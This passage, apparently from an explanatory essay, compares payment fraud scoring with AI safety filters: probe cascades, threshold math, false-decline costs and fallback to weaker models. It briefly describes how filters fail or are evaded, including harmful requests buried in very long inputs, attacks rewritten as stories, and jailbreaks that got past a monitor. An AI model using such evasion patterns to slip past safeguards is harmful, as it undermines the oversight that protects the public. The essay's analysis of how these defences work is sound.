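The probe uses almost no computation, so the formula gives a total of about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold reduction. They compare all four systems on a scale that sets the computation used by the older pair of classifiers at 100.

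| System | Computation | Real requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is a share of the old filter's cost, not of the whole service's cost. If the old filter added about 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1 percent.

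The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but the older design in the table refused only 0.073 percent. The cascade of two classifiers refused 0.036 percent, less than the final system. These differences are hard to interpret because the four systems did not all protect the same model, and the final system's figure comes from a month in which it scored real traffic without blocking anything. The cascade clearly reduced the compute needed for filtering, but the table does not show that adding the probe reduced refusals.

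### Google's probes and very long requests

Google also uses probes in its Gemini models. Kramár and colleagues developed these probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from ordinary security work. Their cascade allows a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above an upper one, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls in between.

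Unlike Anthropic's system, this cascade can block a request on the probe's score alone. That saves computation on obvious attacks, but it also means an innocent request with a very high score is blocked without a second check.

The team compared the classifiers using a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe scored 2.64 percent, and the language model filter, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 2.04 percent. A cascade of the two had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing to run, Flash processed about 2 percent of requests, assuming they were of average length. Sending about 8 percent to Flash reduced the error further. The margins of uncertainty are wide and often overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

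Very long requests exposed a serious weakness in the probes. Gemini can accept about a million tokens at once, enough for several large programs. The team trained most of its probes on short requests, then tested them on harmful requests surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

A probe that averages its scores over the whole text fails this test. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is about −1. A probe that uses only the highest score detects the harmful passage, but any of the 900,000 harmless tokens could trigger a false alarm. The selected probe takes a weighted average of the scores in every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

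| Filter | Harmful long requests missed | Harmless long requests flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe using the average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe using a learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest token scores | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe (highest ten-token average) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Learned weighted average, trained on long requests | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% |

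Another version of the probe, which uses the highest token scores, missed none of the harmful long requests but flagged 82 percent of the harmless ones. Training on long requests works but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for the full set do not fit in the training chips' memory. The selected probe gets most of the benefit from a better way of combining scores.

Anthropic's running average also limits how far old text can dilute a harmful passage. In Google's tests, a simpler probe with a running average missed only 1.7 percent of harmful long requests but flagged 13.6 percent of harmless ones. That probe read a single layer and did not use Anthropic's training method, so Anthropic's probe may do better. Anthropic's tests on stored jailbreaks do not show whether it does on such long requests, because they cut off each exchange at 20,000 tokens.

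If the probe in a cascade gives a harmful request a confidently low score, the request never reaches the language model, even if that model would have flagged it. Google's selected probe missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21 percent. A cascade of the two can catch the additional attacks Flash detects only if the probe's scores are uncertain enough to send them to Flash.

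### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

The fast check can also have a simpler task than the slower one. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run programs, describes such a cascade. A fast classifier decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower model reasons about whether the content would help someone build a biological weapon. The cascade covers the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answer.

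The topic classifier caught 96.0 percent of biology-related content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in its test. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined catch rate of about 80 percent, but only as an illustration, because OpenAI measured them on different material. The classifier's test resembled everyday traffic, while the monitor's included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of it, so the monitor would probably do better on ordinary attempts. Improving the monitor would not help the cascade catch dangerous biology content that the topic classifier misses.

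A topic filter is easier to train than a filter that looks for harm because it doesn't have to tell a vaccine researcher from someone with bad intentions, but it escalates both. The compute it saves therefore depends on what users talk about. If the topic check takes almost no compute and 2 percent of conversations concern biology, the cascade uses about 2 percent of the compute needed to run the monitor on everything. On a service for biology students, where the share might be 80 percent, it saves very little. Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges directly, so how often it escalates should depend less on the subject.

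OpenAI has used the same arrangement more widely. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers choose which content it reviews. Staff can change its policy without retraining it, much as Mastercard's customers can change their fraud rules. At a new launch, OpenAI often starts with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns more. Even with selective use, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 percent of all computation in some launches.

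A slower check isn't always more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two public models built in the same way as Safety Reasoner. It warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. In a test that required the right label under several policies at once, Safety Reasoner was right 52.2 percent of the time and the larger public model 46.3 percent. According to the report, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously to avoid delaying the user.

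By mid-2026, OpenAI was reading activations too. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the family's two larger models, Sol and Terra, have "activation classifiers" for sensitive subjects, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, an alarm pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company built on these improvements for its next model, Astra. All three companies have now adopted classifiers that reuse the protected model's own computation.

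### Probes and card profiles

A probe checks a conversation using activations the model has already computed, much as a fraud system checks a transaction using the card's running profile. Both live checks therefore need only a small calculation.

But the profile contains information from earlier purchases, while the activations reflect only the conversation the model is processing. A probe can't detect whether the same user asked ten similar questions yesterday unless the provider includes that history in the text or keeps a separate record.

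A card profile also outlasts the model that uses it. If a customer's average purchase is $45, it's still $45 after the bank installs a new fraud model. But an activation that helps to signal danger in one language model may mean something unrelated in the next, which may also have a different number of layers. So a provider needs to train a new probe, test it and set its threshold for each model. Anthropic's researchers did most of their experiments with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the system they deployed needed one for Sonnet 4.5.

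Training the probe takes little compute compared with training a separate classifier. Most of that compute goes to running the protected model over the training examples to produce its activations. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute these during training than to store and reload them, and they could test several probes on the same activations at once. The repeated testing is probably the larger burden, because a weakness in the new probe limits the whole cascade from the day the model is released.

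A separate classifier avoids this problem because it reads ordinary text. Anthropic used classifiers based on Claude Haiku 4.5 to protect both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A text classifier is also the practical choice for a business that rents access to another company's model, because the business normally receives the model's answers but not its activations. It can use a probe only if the model's provider runs one and shares the result, whereas a card issuer can buy a fraud score from a network and combine it with its own records.

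## Where to set the blocking threshold

Whether a system uses one check or a cascade, it produces a risk score and has to decide whether to block. A 50 percent threshold blocks whatever is more likely to be fraudulent than honest. This minimizes losses only if blocking an honest payment costs as much as allowing a fraudulent one, which is rarely the case.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, F the cost of blocking an honest customer and L the loss from a miss. Blocking costs something only if the customer is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Allowing the payment costs something only if it is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × L. Blocking is cheaper when

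p × L > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + L)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gives the same formula for security staff who sort warnings of possible break-ins. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so if a miss costs nine times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 10 percent.

Suppose a shop receives a $100 order for goods that cost it $70. If it blocks an honest customer, it loses its $30 margin, so F is $30. If it ships the goods to a thief and the cardholder disputes the payment, it loses the $70 of goods and pays a $15 dispute fee, so L is $85. The threshold is 30 / (30 + 85), or 26 percent.

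The honest customer may also shop elsewhere next time. If that costs the shop another $30 in future business, F rises to $60 and the threshold to 60 / (60 + 85), or 41 percent. The shop would then accept an order with a 35 percent probability of fraud, which it would block if it ignored future business.

Amazon uses a formula of this kind in production. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) derives it for deciding whether to pass an order or send it to a human investigator. Its F includes the profit margin and the cost of "friction", which is either a coupon for the wrongly investigated customer or a drop in that customer's long-term spending. If investigation is free, the formula gives the same 26 and 41 percent. A $5 investigation raises the second threshold to 45 percent, because stopping a thief now costs money too.

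The threshold also depends on the size of the order. The table uses the same 30 percent margin, $15 dispute fee and $30 of lost future business.

| Order | F | L | Threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $20 | $36 | $29 | 55% |
| $100 | $60 | $85 | 41% |
| $1,000 | $330 | $715 | 32% |

The lost future business is $30 in every row, so it matters less in a large order. Butler and colleagues say it would be wrong to use the simpler method of multiplying the price by the probability of fraud and investigating the orders with the highest results, because a shop would then investigate almost every expensive order and delay its best customers.

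An issuing bank's costs are very different from a shop's. If the bank earns a 1.75 percent fee on a $100 payment and refunds the full $100 after fraud, its F is $1.75 and its threshold is 1.7 percent. If it counted only these costs, it would decline many payments that the shop would accept.

The formula works only if the risk score is a true probability, so that about 26 in 100 payments with a score of 26 percent turn out to be fraudulent. Many scores, such as Mastercard's scale from 001 to 998, are not probabilities, so a team has to convert them first or find the threshold by trial. *SecureBank* (2025) takes the second approach. It assigns a cost of 1 to a false positive and 50 to a miss, then tries every score in a set of past payments as the threshold. The threshold with the lowest total cost produced 34 false positives and 13 misses, for a total of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. With true probabilities,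 the same costs would give a threshold of 1/51, or about 2 percent. The paper describes the 50 as an assumption for the experiment, not an estimate of what fraud costs banks.

### How much a false decline costs

A shop can look up what its goods cost, so it knows most of L. It knows much less about F because, as Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* points out, a business can't always tell why someone abandoned a purchase. Records can also hide false positives. According to *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for E-Commerce Order Fraud Evaluation* (2022), if a shop closes an honest customer's account and the customer gives up on getting it back, the shop's records still list that customer as a fraudster.

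The best academic evidence on customer loss concerns fraud itself, so it belongs in L. Vamsi Kanuri of the University of Notre Dame and two colleagues studied 422,953 customers of a large American bank over five years. *Banks that identify fraudsters increase loyalty* (Roddel, 2025) reports that customers who suffered fraud were 40 percent more likely to leave than other customers if the bank never found out who did it, and 62 percent less likely to leave if it did. If 5 percent of customers normally leave, 7 percent of the first group and about 2 percent of the second would leave.

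The comparison was not randomized. Banks probably solve some kinds of fraud more often than others, and the kind of fraud may also affect whether a customer stays. But a follow-up experiment supported the researchers' explanation that customers stay when they trust the bank to protect their accounts. The result matters for the threshold because it means an unsolved fraud costs a bank more than the refund.

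The most useful figures on false declines come from Fiserv, which processes cards for about 3,000 clients. It looked at how people used their cards, whereas most other evidence comes from asking them. According to American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*, the number of active cards fell 20 percent among those with two or more false declines, and monthly spending on such cards fell 15 percent compared with cards that had none. But the owners of these cards had already been spending more, $2,100 a month against $850 on cards with no false declines, probably because people who buy more have more chances to be declined. Fiserv also sells a product meant to reduce false declines.

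Even so, the Fiserv figures allow a rough estimate of an issuer's F. A 15 percent drop from $2,100 a month is $315, so at a 1.75 percent fee the issuer loses about $5.50 a month. If the drop lasts a year and two false declines caused it, each cost the issuer about $33 in fees. Adding that to the $1.75 fee lost on the blocked payment raises the issuer's threshold on a $100 payment from under 2 percent to about 25 percent. An issuer that ignores lost loyalty may therefore block far too many payments.

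The industry's most repeated figures are weaker. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Overcoming False Positives* estimated that American issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of payments in a year, and reported that 26 percent of declined cardholders shopped less at the merchant afterwards and 32 percent stopped entirely. These results came from a survey of 3,200 consumers, and Riskified, which sells fraud prevention, sponsored the paper. When Mastercard launched its Decision Intelligence score, PYMNTS repeated the $118 billion but described it as roughly 15 percent of all transactions, whereas the survey found that 15 percent of cardholders had been declined at least once.

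Other estimates are far apart. ATM Marketplace reported $264 billion in false declines in the United States in 2016, while Oxford Economics (2020) put merchants' annual losses at $20.3 billion. Part of the gap exists because a customer who pays with another card adds to the total declined but costs the merchant nothing. Oxford Economics estimated that $12.7 billion of the $20.3 billion went to competitors and $7.6 billion was lost altogether. Estimates of the share of consumers affected also differ. *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018) put it at 6.7 percent for 2017, less than half of Javelin's earlier 15 percent.

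Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reported that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. This figure, like Fiserv's, is about repeated declines, so neither source shows how much a first decline costs. The evidence supports including lost future business in F, but not any particular amount.

### A better model with the wrong threshold

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) at MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA tested how far a better model could reduce false declines. The bank's existing system used only the details of the current payment, and they added a profile of the card's earlier payments. They chose the threshold that blocked the fewest legitimate payments while catching at least 89 percent of fraud.

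The test covered 1.852 million payments.

| | False positives | Their cost | Misses | Their cost | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, first threshold | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, adjusted for amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The first threshold removed 81 percent of the false positives, yet the total cost rose by half because the old system was much better at catching expensive fraud. The new model missed only about 500 more frauds, but the average missed fraud was €122 instead of €26.

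The team then multiplied each probability by the payment amount before applying a threshold. A €1,000 payment with a 5 percent probability of fraud ranked the same as a €100 payment with a 50 percent probability. With this change, the new model had 54 percent fewer false positives than the old system, and its total cost was 43 percent lower.

Butler and colleagues advise against this method. It saved money here partly because the researchers assumed that blocking an honest customer costs very little. They expected half of the blocked sales to succeed on a second try and the bank to lose a 1.75 percent fee on the rest, an average of 88 cents per blocked €100 payment. They left customer retention for later work. If each false decline also cost €1 in future business, the new model's advantage would grow from about €190,000 to €345,000.

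Later systems also reduced both kinds of error. *Microsoft Uses Machine Learning and Optimization to Reduce E-Commerce Fraud* (Nanduri, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 2016 and 2018 Microsoft cut its fraud loss by 0.52 percent, which saved $75 million, and cut its rate of incorrect rejections by 1.38 percent. The share of its payments that banks authorized also rose by 7.7 percentage points. But false positives remain a problem across the industry. In 2026, Visa cited a report in which they were still rising even though fraud had fallen for a second year.

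### How often a block is correct

The share of blocks that are correct depends on the base rate as well as on the filter. Stripe puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments and says it wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate ones. It does not give a catch rate, but if the rate were 80 percent, the system would block 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments in every million. It would also block 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so about 44 percent of its blocks would be correct.

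Stripe's fraud rate is close to the official one for credit cards. The Federal Reserve (2018) counted 11.7 fraudulent payments per 10,000 on American credit cards in 2016, and 4.6 on debit cards. The Kansas City Fed (2026) reports that in 2023 the rate of counterfeit fraud was 0.080 percent on debit networks that send separate messages for authorization and clearing, and 0.022 percent on those that combine them.

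The table compares several base rates. The last two rows use the 0.05 percent refusal rate of Anthropic's newest filter, described in the previous section. Nobody has published how many requests to that filter were harmful, so the base rates in both rows are assumptions. Both rows also assume that the filter catches every harmful request, which favors the filter.

| Per million payments or requests | Bad cases | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
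|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud at 1 in 1,000, 0.1% wrongly blocked | 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| Fraud at 4.6 in 10,000, 0.1% wrongly blocked | 460 | 368 | 1,000 | 27% |
| Fraud at 1 in 1,000, 1% wrongly blocked | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Harm at 1 in 10,000, 0.05% of requests blocked | 100 | at most 100 | at least 400 | at most 20% |
| Harm at 1 in a million, 0.05% of requests blocked | 1 | at most 1 | at least 499 | at most 0.2% |

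Test results can hide this effect. The BBVA test used only cards that had suffered fraud at some point, so about 2.3 percent of the payments were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014 percent in the bank's full records. With the first threshold, 41 percent of the new model's blocks were correct. If the model made errors at the same rates across all the bank's cards, only about 0.4 percent of its blocks would be correct. Tests of language model filters have the same weakness when they contain hundreds of harmful and hundreds of safe requests.

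A threshold can be right even if few of the requests it blocks are harmful. In the last row, the filter blocks 499 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Blocking all 500 is better than blocking none if answering the harmful one would do more than 499 times as much damage as wrongly blocking a legitimate one. But the threshold rule applies to each request separately, so the provider should still release any of the 500 whose own probability of harm is below the threshold.

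### When a miss could be catastrophic

Suppose wrongly blocking a chatbot user costs $1 in wasted time and annoyance, while answering a harmful request costs $1 million on average. The filter should then block any request whose probability of being harmful is above 1 / 1,000,001, or about one in a million.

The $1 million is the average loss per harmful answer. It is much lower than the damage from an attack because most people who ask for dangerous help would fail or give up even if they got it. If an attack would cause $10 billion of damage and one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to an attack, the average loss is $1 million.

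Now suppose someone asks how scientists grow viruses to make vaccines. Almost everyone who asks this is a student, a scientist or simply curious. But if one in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, and the answer would help them, the expected cost of answering is $10 and the expected cost of blocking is about $1. The provider should therefore block the question, along with most other questions about growing viruses. The filter would let a request through only if the probability that it was harmless was above 99.9999 percent. Few requests about a dangerous subject meet that standard, so the provider ends up blocking almost the whole subject.

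*From Prediction to Decision* (2026) tested a method of training models to make cheaper decisions on three financial tasks. In card fraud, where bad cases are rare and the costs grow with the amount, ranking payments better changed which ones the system blocked. The other two tasks were choosing which bank customers to offer an incentive to stay and which loans to step in on before they defaulted. Better ranking made no difference in those tasks because, under the costs the researchers specified, the best policy was to intervene in almost every case.

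A language model provider can block most biology requests and still sell help with programming, law and translation, whereas a card issuer that blocked every online purchase of electronics would drive customers to another bank. The provider can also lower F by sending blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

### Claude Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while researchers improved the filters.

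American export restrictions took Fable 5 offline for a time, and users complained about its filters after it returned. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints about programming rather than biology. Words such as "unsafe", "hook" and "vulnerable" in a project's files could send routine coding work to an older model, and one request to find unused lines of code was sent there. Anthropic had deliberately given these filters a wide safety margin too.

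On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology filter that, in its tests, sent about 85 percent fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model than the old filter did. The team had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rules, and retrained the classifier.

Fable 5 now answers everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and gives doctors more help with clinical work. It still doesn't answer requests in areas such as virology, toxicology and molecular design that Anthropic calls dual-use, meaning the answers could serve legitimate work or serious harm. Those requests go to another model, Claude Opus 5.

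Raising the old filter's threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but only by allowing more misses. A better filter can avoid those extra misses because, once it reliably recognizes a question about cholesterol results as harmless, it assigns the question a probability of harm below even a very low threshold. The 85 percent figure does not show whether the new filter also misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says it verified that the filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement gives no miss rate.

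The new filter also keeps a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* recommends a similar precaution, escalating an uncertain alert even if its score is slightly below the threshold. A margin makes sense when the team doubts the scores. If the scores were exact probabilities, the threshold would already account for how harmful a miss is, and a margin would only block additional legitimate requests.

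### The same question to a stronger model

The threshold depends on the model as well as the question. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that Opus 5 never switches to another model for biology questions, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable and has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. When a user asks Opus 5.5 a dual-use virology question, Opus 5 answers instead.

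Suppose that one in 100,000 people who ask either model a certain question intend harm, and that F is again $1. If a harmful answer from the older model costs $10,000 on average, the threshold is about one in 10,000 and the model should answer. If the stronger model's help raises that cost to $1 million, the threshold falls to about one in a million and the filter should block the answer.

A provider therefore has to reconsider the threshold for each new model, even if its filter works just as well as before. The nearest equivalent in payments is a shop that starts selling $1,000 phones alongside $20 phone cases. It needs a lower threshold for the phones, as in the earlier table.

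### Disputes over the costs

All of this depends on L, and critics can reasonably object that nobody knows the cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. Payment researchers have a milder version of this problem. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (Showalter and Wu, 2019) quotes an earlier warning that "the cost of a fraud is not easy to define". That cost includes the stolen money, staff time, lost trust and the victim's trouble in getting a new card.

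Showalter and Wu compared fraud models on 284,807 real card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, and found no correlation between a model's F1 score, which ignores costs, and the money it saved. A threshold chosen without considering L and F still implies a ratio between them, and writing that ratio down at least lets other people dispute it. For example, a provider that blocks at a 1 percent probability of harm is treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false positive.

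But uncertainty about L matters much more in the catastrophic case. If the true L is twice the estimate made by the shop in the first example, its threshold should be 15 percent instead of 26 percent. A provider might be wrong about L by a factor of 1,000, which is the difference between a threshold of one in a thousand and one in a million. The first might block only the most suspicious requests, and the second almost all requests on a subject.

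The probability of harm is just as hard to estimate at that level. To check whether one in a million requests with a given score is harmful, a team would need to label many millions of them correctly. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. That is evidence that dangerous users exist, but not of how many use a chatbot. The rule can justify a very low threshold for catastrophic misuse, but it can't justify choosing one in a million over one in 100,000.

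A cost of $1 per wrongful block may be far too low, because it leaves out the loss from blocked medical work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that causes the disease they want to prevent. If one in 1,000 wrongly blocked biology requests would have contributed $10,000 to medical research, the average cost of a wrongful block would rise by $10, so F would become $11 and the threshold would rise from one in a million to 11 in a million. If most of the blocked requests came from researchers, the threshold would rise much further.

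These losses are easy to overlook because Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the content was outside the range that the filter is supposed to catch. Dual-use research is inside that range, so a vaccine researcher whose legitimate request goes to a weaker model is not counted. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that its filters on Opus 5 and 5.5 stop before any answer appears. It does this to deter coordinated attacks on the filters, and says biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives. An honest user who is blocked this way therefore loses the better answer and still pays for the request.

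Stronger models also make F larger. A model that can help someone build a weapon can probably also help someone find a treatment, so the possible harm and the possible benefit both grow. The threshold should fall only if the harm grows faster. Anthropic evidently thinks the harm is growing faster for now, but it also calls medicine and biology the greatest opportunity for AI and has opened a programme that gives verified life science organizations more permissive access. If only known researchers can join, a smaller share of requests is likely to be harmful, and the same threshold lets a larger share through.

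Another objection is that a determined person could find much of the information elsewhere. This would reduce L, because a filter prevents only the harm that its own model would have added. If nine out of ten attackers would succeed equally well without the model, L falls by 90 percent and a threshold of one in a million rises to about one in 100,000. A shop doesn't need this correction, because it still saves its $85 even though the thief may well take the stolen card to another shop.

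Anthropic replies that, according to its own assessments, Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else". That is plausible for a long research project where the model plans steps and solves problems as they arise, but much less so for a single textbook fact, where the model adds little to what a library offers. The August change fits this distinction, since most of what Fable 5 now answers is ordinary health and educational material. The case for such a low threshold would also weaken if another company offered an equally capable model with weaker filters, because blocking the same request on Fable 5 would then prevent less harm.

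## Responses between allowing and blocking

The threshold rule is designed for a system that can only allow or block. Many payment systems can also use a step-up check, which requires extra proof from the customer, such as a one-time code, when a payment looks risky. If the system flags an honest customer by mistake, the customer usually loses a few seconds and the shop keeps the sale.

### Two thresholds instead of one

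With a third response, the system needs two thresholds. It challenges the customer above the lower one and blocks the payment above the upper one. Let a be the share of honest customers who give up at the challenge, and s the share of thieves who get past it. With p, F and L as before, the expected cost of a challenge is

(1 − p) × a × F + p × s × L

A challenge is cheaper than allowing the payment when

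p / (1 − p) > (a × F) / ((1 − s) × L)

and blocking is cheaper than a challenge when

p / (1 − p) > ((1 − a) × F) / (s × L)

In the earlier example of a $100 order, F was $60, L was $85 and the single threshold was 41 percent. The table shows the two thresholds for the same order under different assumptions about the challenge.

| Honest customers who give up | Thieves who get through | Challenge above | Block above |
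|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 10% | 4% | 87% |
| 20% | 10% | 14% | 85% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 53% |
| 5% | 95% | 41% | 41% |

In the first row, the shop challenges an order with a 60 percent probability of fraud instead of blocking it. It also challenges an order with a 10 percent probability, which it would previously have accepted. A cheap challenge therefore interrupts more honest customers than blocking did, though far fewer of them lose their purchase.

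In the last row, thieves pass the challenge as often as honest customers do, and the two thresholds are equal. The challenge is then useless, because passing it doesn't help distinguish thieves from honest customers. In general, a challenge helps only if a + s is less than 1.

### How 3-D Secure works

3-D Secure, the card networks' standard for step-up checks on online purchases, runs before authorization. When the customer orders the $80 shoes, the shop's software sends details of the purchase, the delivery address and the customer's device to the issuer through the card network. The issuer's software uses these and the customer's history to estimate the risk.

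If the risk is low, the issuer confirms the customer's identity without showing the customer anything. If the risk is higher, the issuer challenges the customer, usually by asking for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN in its app, or by sending a one-time code to type in. The issuer then returns a cryptographic proof of the result, which the shop attaches to the authorization request. The issuer can still decline the payment, for example because the customer has reached the credit limit.

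Where no law requires a challenge, the issuer can choose its own threshold. European Union law makes the challenge the default for online payments. The rule, called strong customer authentication, requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the proof must also apply only to that amount and payee, so a thief who steals the code for a €20 purchase can't use it to spend €2,000.

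Silent approval does not meet this requirement, so a bank needs an exemption to skip the challenge. One exemption covers small contactless payments, and another covers payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted. The exemption closest to fraud scoring is for low-risk online payments. A payment company can use it only if it scores payments in real time and keeps its fraud rate within the limits the EU set in its 2018 technical standards.

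| Largest payment that can skip the challenge | Highest fraud rate for online card payments | Highest fraud rate for online bank transfers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type, measured over a quarter. Suppose a company handles €1 billion of online card payments in a quarter and €500,000 of them are fraudulent. Its rate is 0.05 percent, so it can skip the challenge for low-risk payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €700,000 in each of the next two quarters, the rate is 0.07 percent and the payment limit drops to €100. The company can return to the €250 limit after one quarter with a low enough fraud rate.

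The rule gives companies a commercial reason to catch fraud, since those with less of it are allowed to interrupt fewer customers. It also lets a regulator control how often customers are interrupted without approving any company's scoring model. A similar rule for language models would need a measured rate of misuse, which is much harder to obtain than a fraud rate.

### Fraud with and without authentication

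The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect fraud figures from payment companies across the European Economic Area (the EU and three neighbouring countries). According to EBA (2025), payments with strong authentication generally had less fraud than those without it, and the difference was clearest for cards. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law does not require strong authentication and shops often don't use it.

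Authentication would prevent about 94 percent of card fraud if it explained the whole gap, but its real effect is probably smaller. Purchases from distant shops may be riskier anyway, and thieves who can't pass the challenge in Europe have a reason to use stolen cards elsewhere, which widens the gap without reducing fraud by the same amount. Losses on cards issued in the area still rose by 29 percent in 2024, to €1.329 billion.

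Another problem with comparing all payments with and without authentication is that most unauthenticated payments are small. Low-value contactless purchases made up 79 percent of them in 2024, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem*. A low fraud rate on coffees and bus tickets would not show that a bank could safely skip authentication on a €400 phone.

The EBA's announcement does not report how many purchases customers abandoned at the challenge, so these figures show much of the benefit of authentication but little of its downside. A shop can and should measure its own abandonment rate. In the earlier table, when the share of honest customers who give up rises from 5 to 20 percent, the point at which a challenge is worthwhile rises from 4 to 14 percent.

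### Falling back to a weaker model

The most common middle response for a language model is fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses different fallbacks for different subjects. If its filters flag a request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 for help attacking computer systems, such as writing a program that exploits a security flaw, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Dual-use biology requests and a small set of requests about building leading language models go from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5.

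The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still in the conversation, but editing the request often helps. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to rewrite the request or send it to the weaker model. Developers who use the models through their own programs have to set up fallback themselves.

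The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A user can therefore lose access to the stronger model because of a web page the model opened, even if they typed nothing suspicious.

The formulas for a challenge also work for fallback if a is the share of the answer's value that an honest user loses and s is the share of the expected harm that remains. Suppose again that refusing an honest user costs $1, and that a harmful answer costs an average of $1 million if it comes from the stronger model and $10,000 if it comes from the weaker one, so s is 1 percent. If getting the weaker answer costs an honest user 20 cents, a is 20 percent. The provider should then use fallback when the probability of harm is between about one in 5 million and one in 12,500, and refuse when it is higher.

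Without fallback, the threshold for refusing was one in a million. Like the challenge at the checkout, fallback is a milder response, so it is justified for more requests. This helps explain why Anthropic could send almost all biology questions to a weaker model when it launched Fable 5.

Fallback also differs from a challenge because the user has no way to clear the suspicion. A cardholder who enters the right code completes the purchase, but a user whose request falls back gets the weaker answer however honest the request was. For someone asking about a cholesterol test, that answer may be nearly as good. But Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If a drug researcher loses 95 percent of the value, fallback is worthwhile only when the probability of misuse is between about one in a million and one in 200,000, and the researcher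 would hardly notice the difference between fallback and refusal.

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning instead of falling back to a weaker model. Competitors can use that reasoning for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The filters block requests to repeat the reasoning word for word or write all of it to an external file, but users can still ask why the model did something. Blocking makes sense here because the weaker model's reasoning would also be useful to a competitor, while an honest user can usually manage with an ordinary explanation.

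### Verified access for professionals

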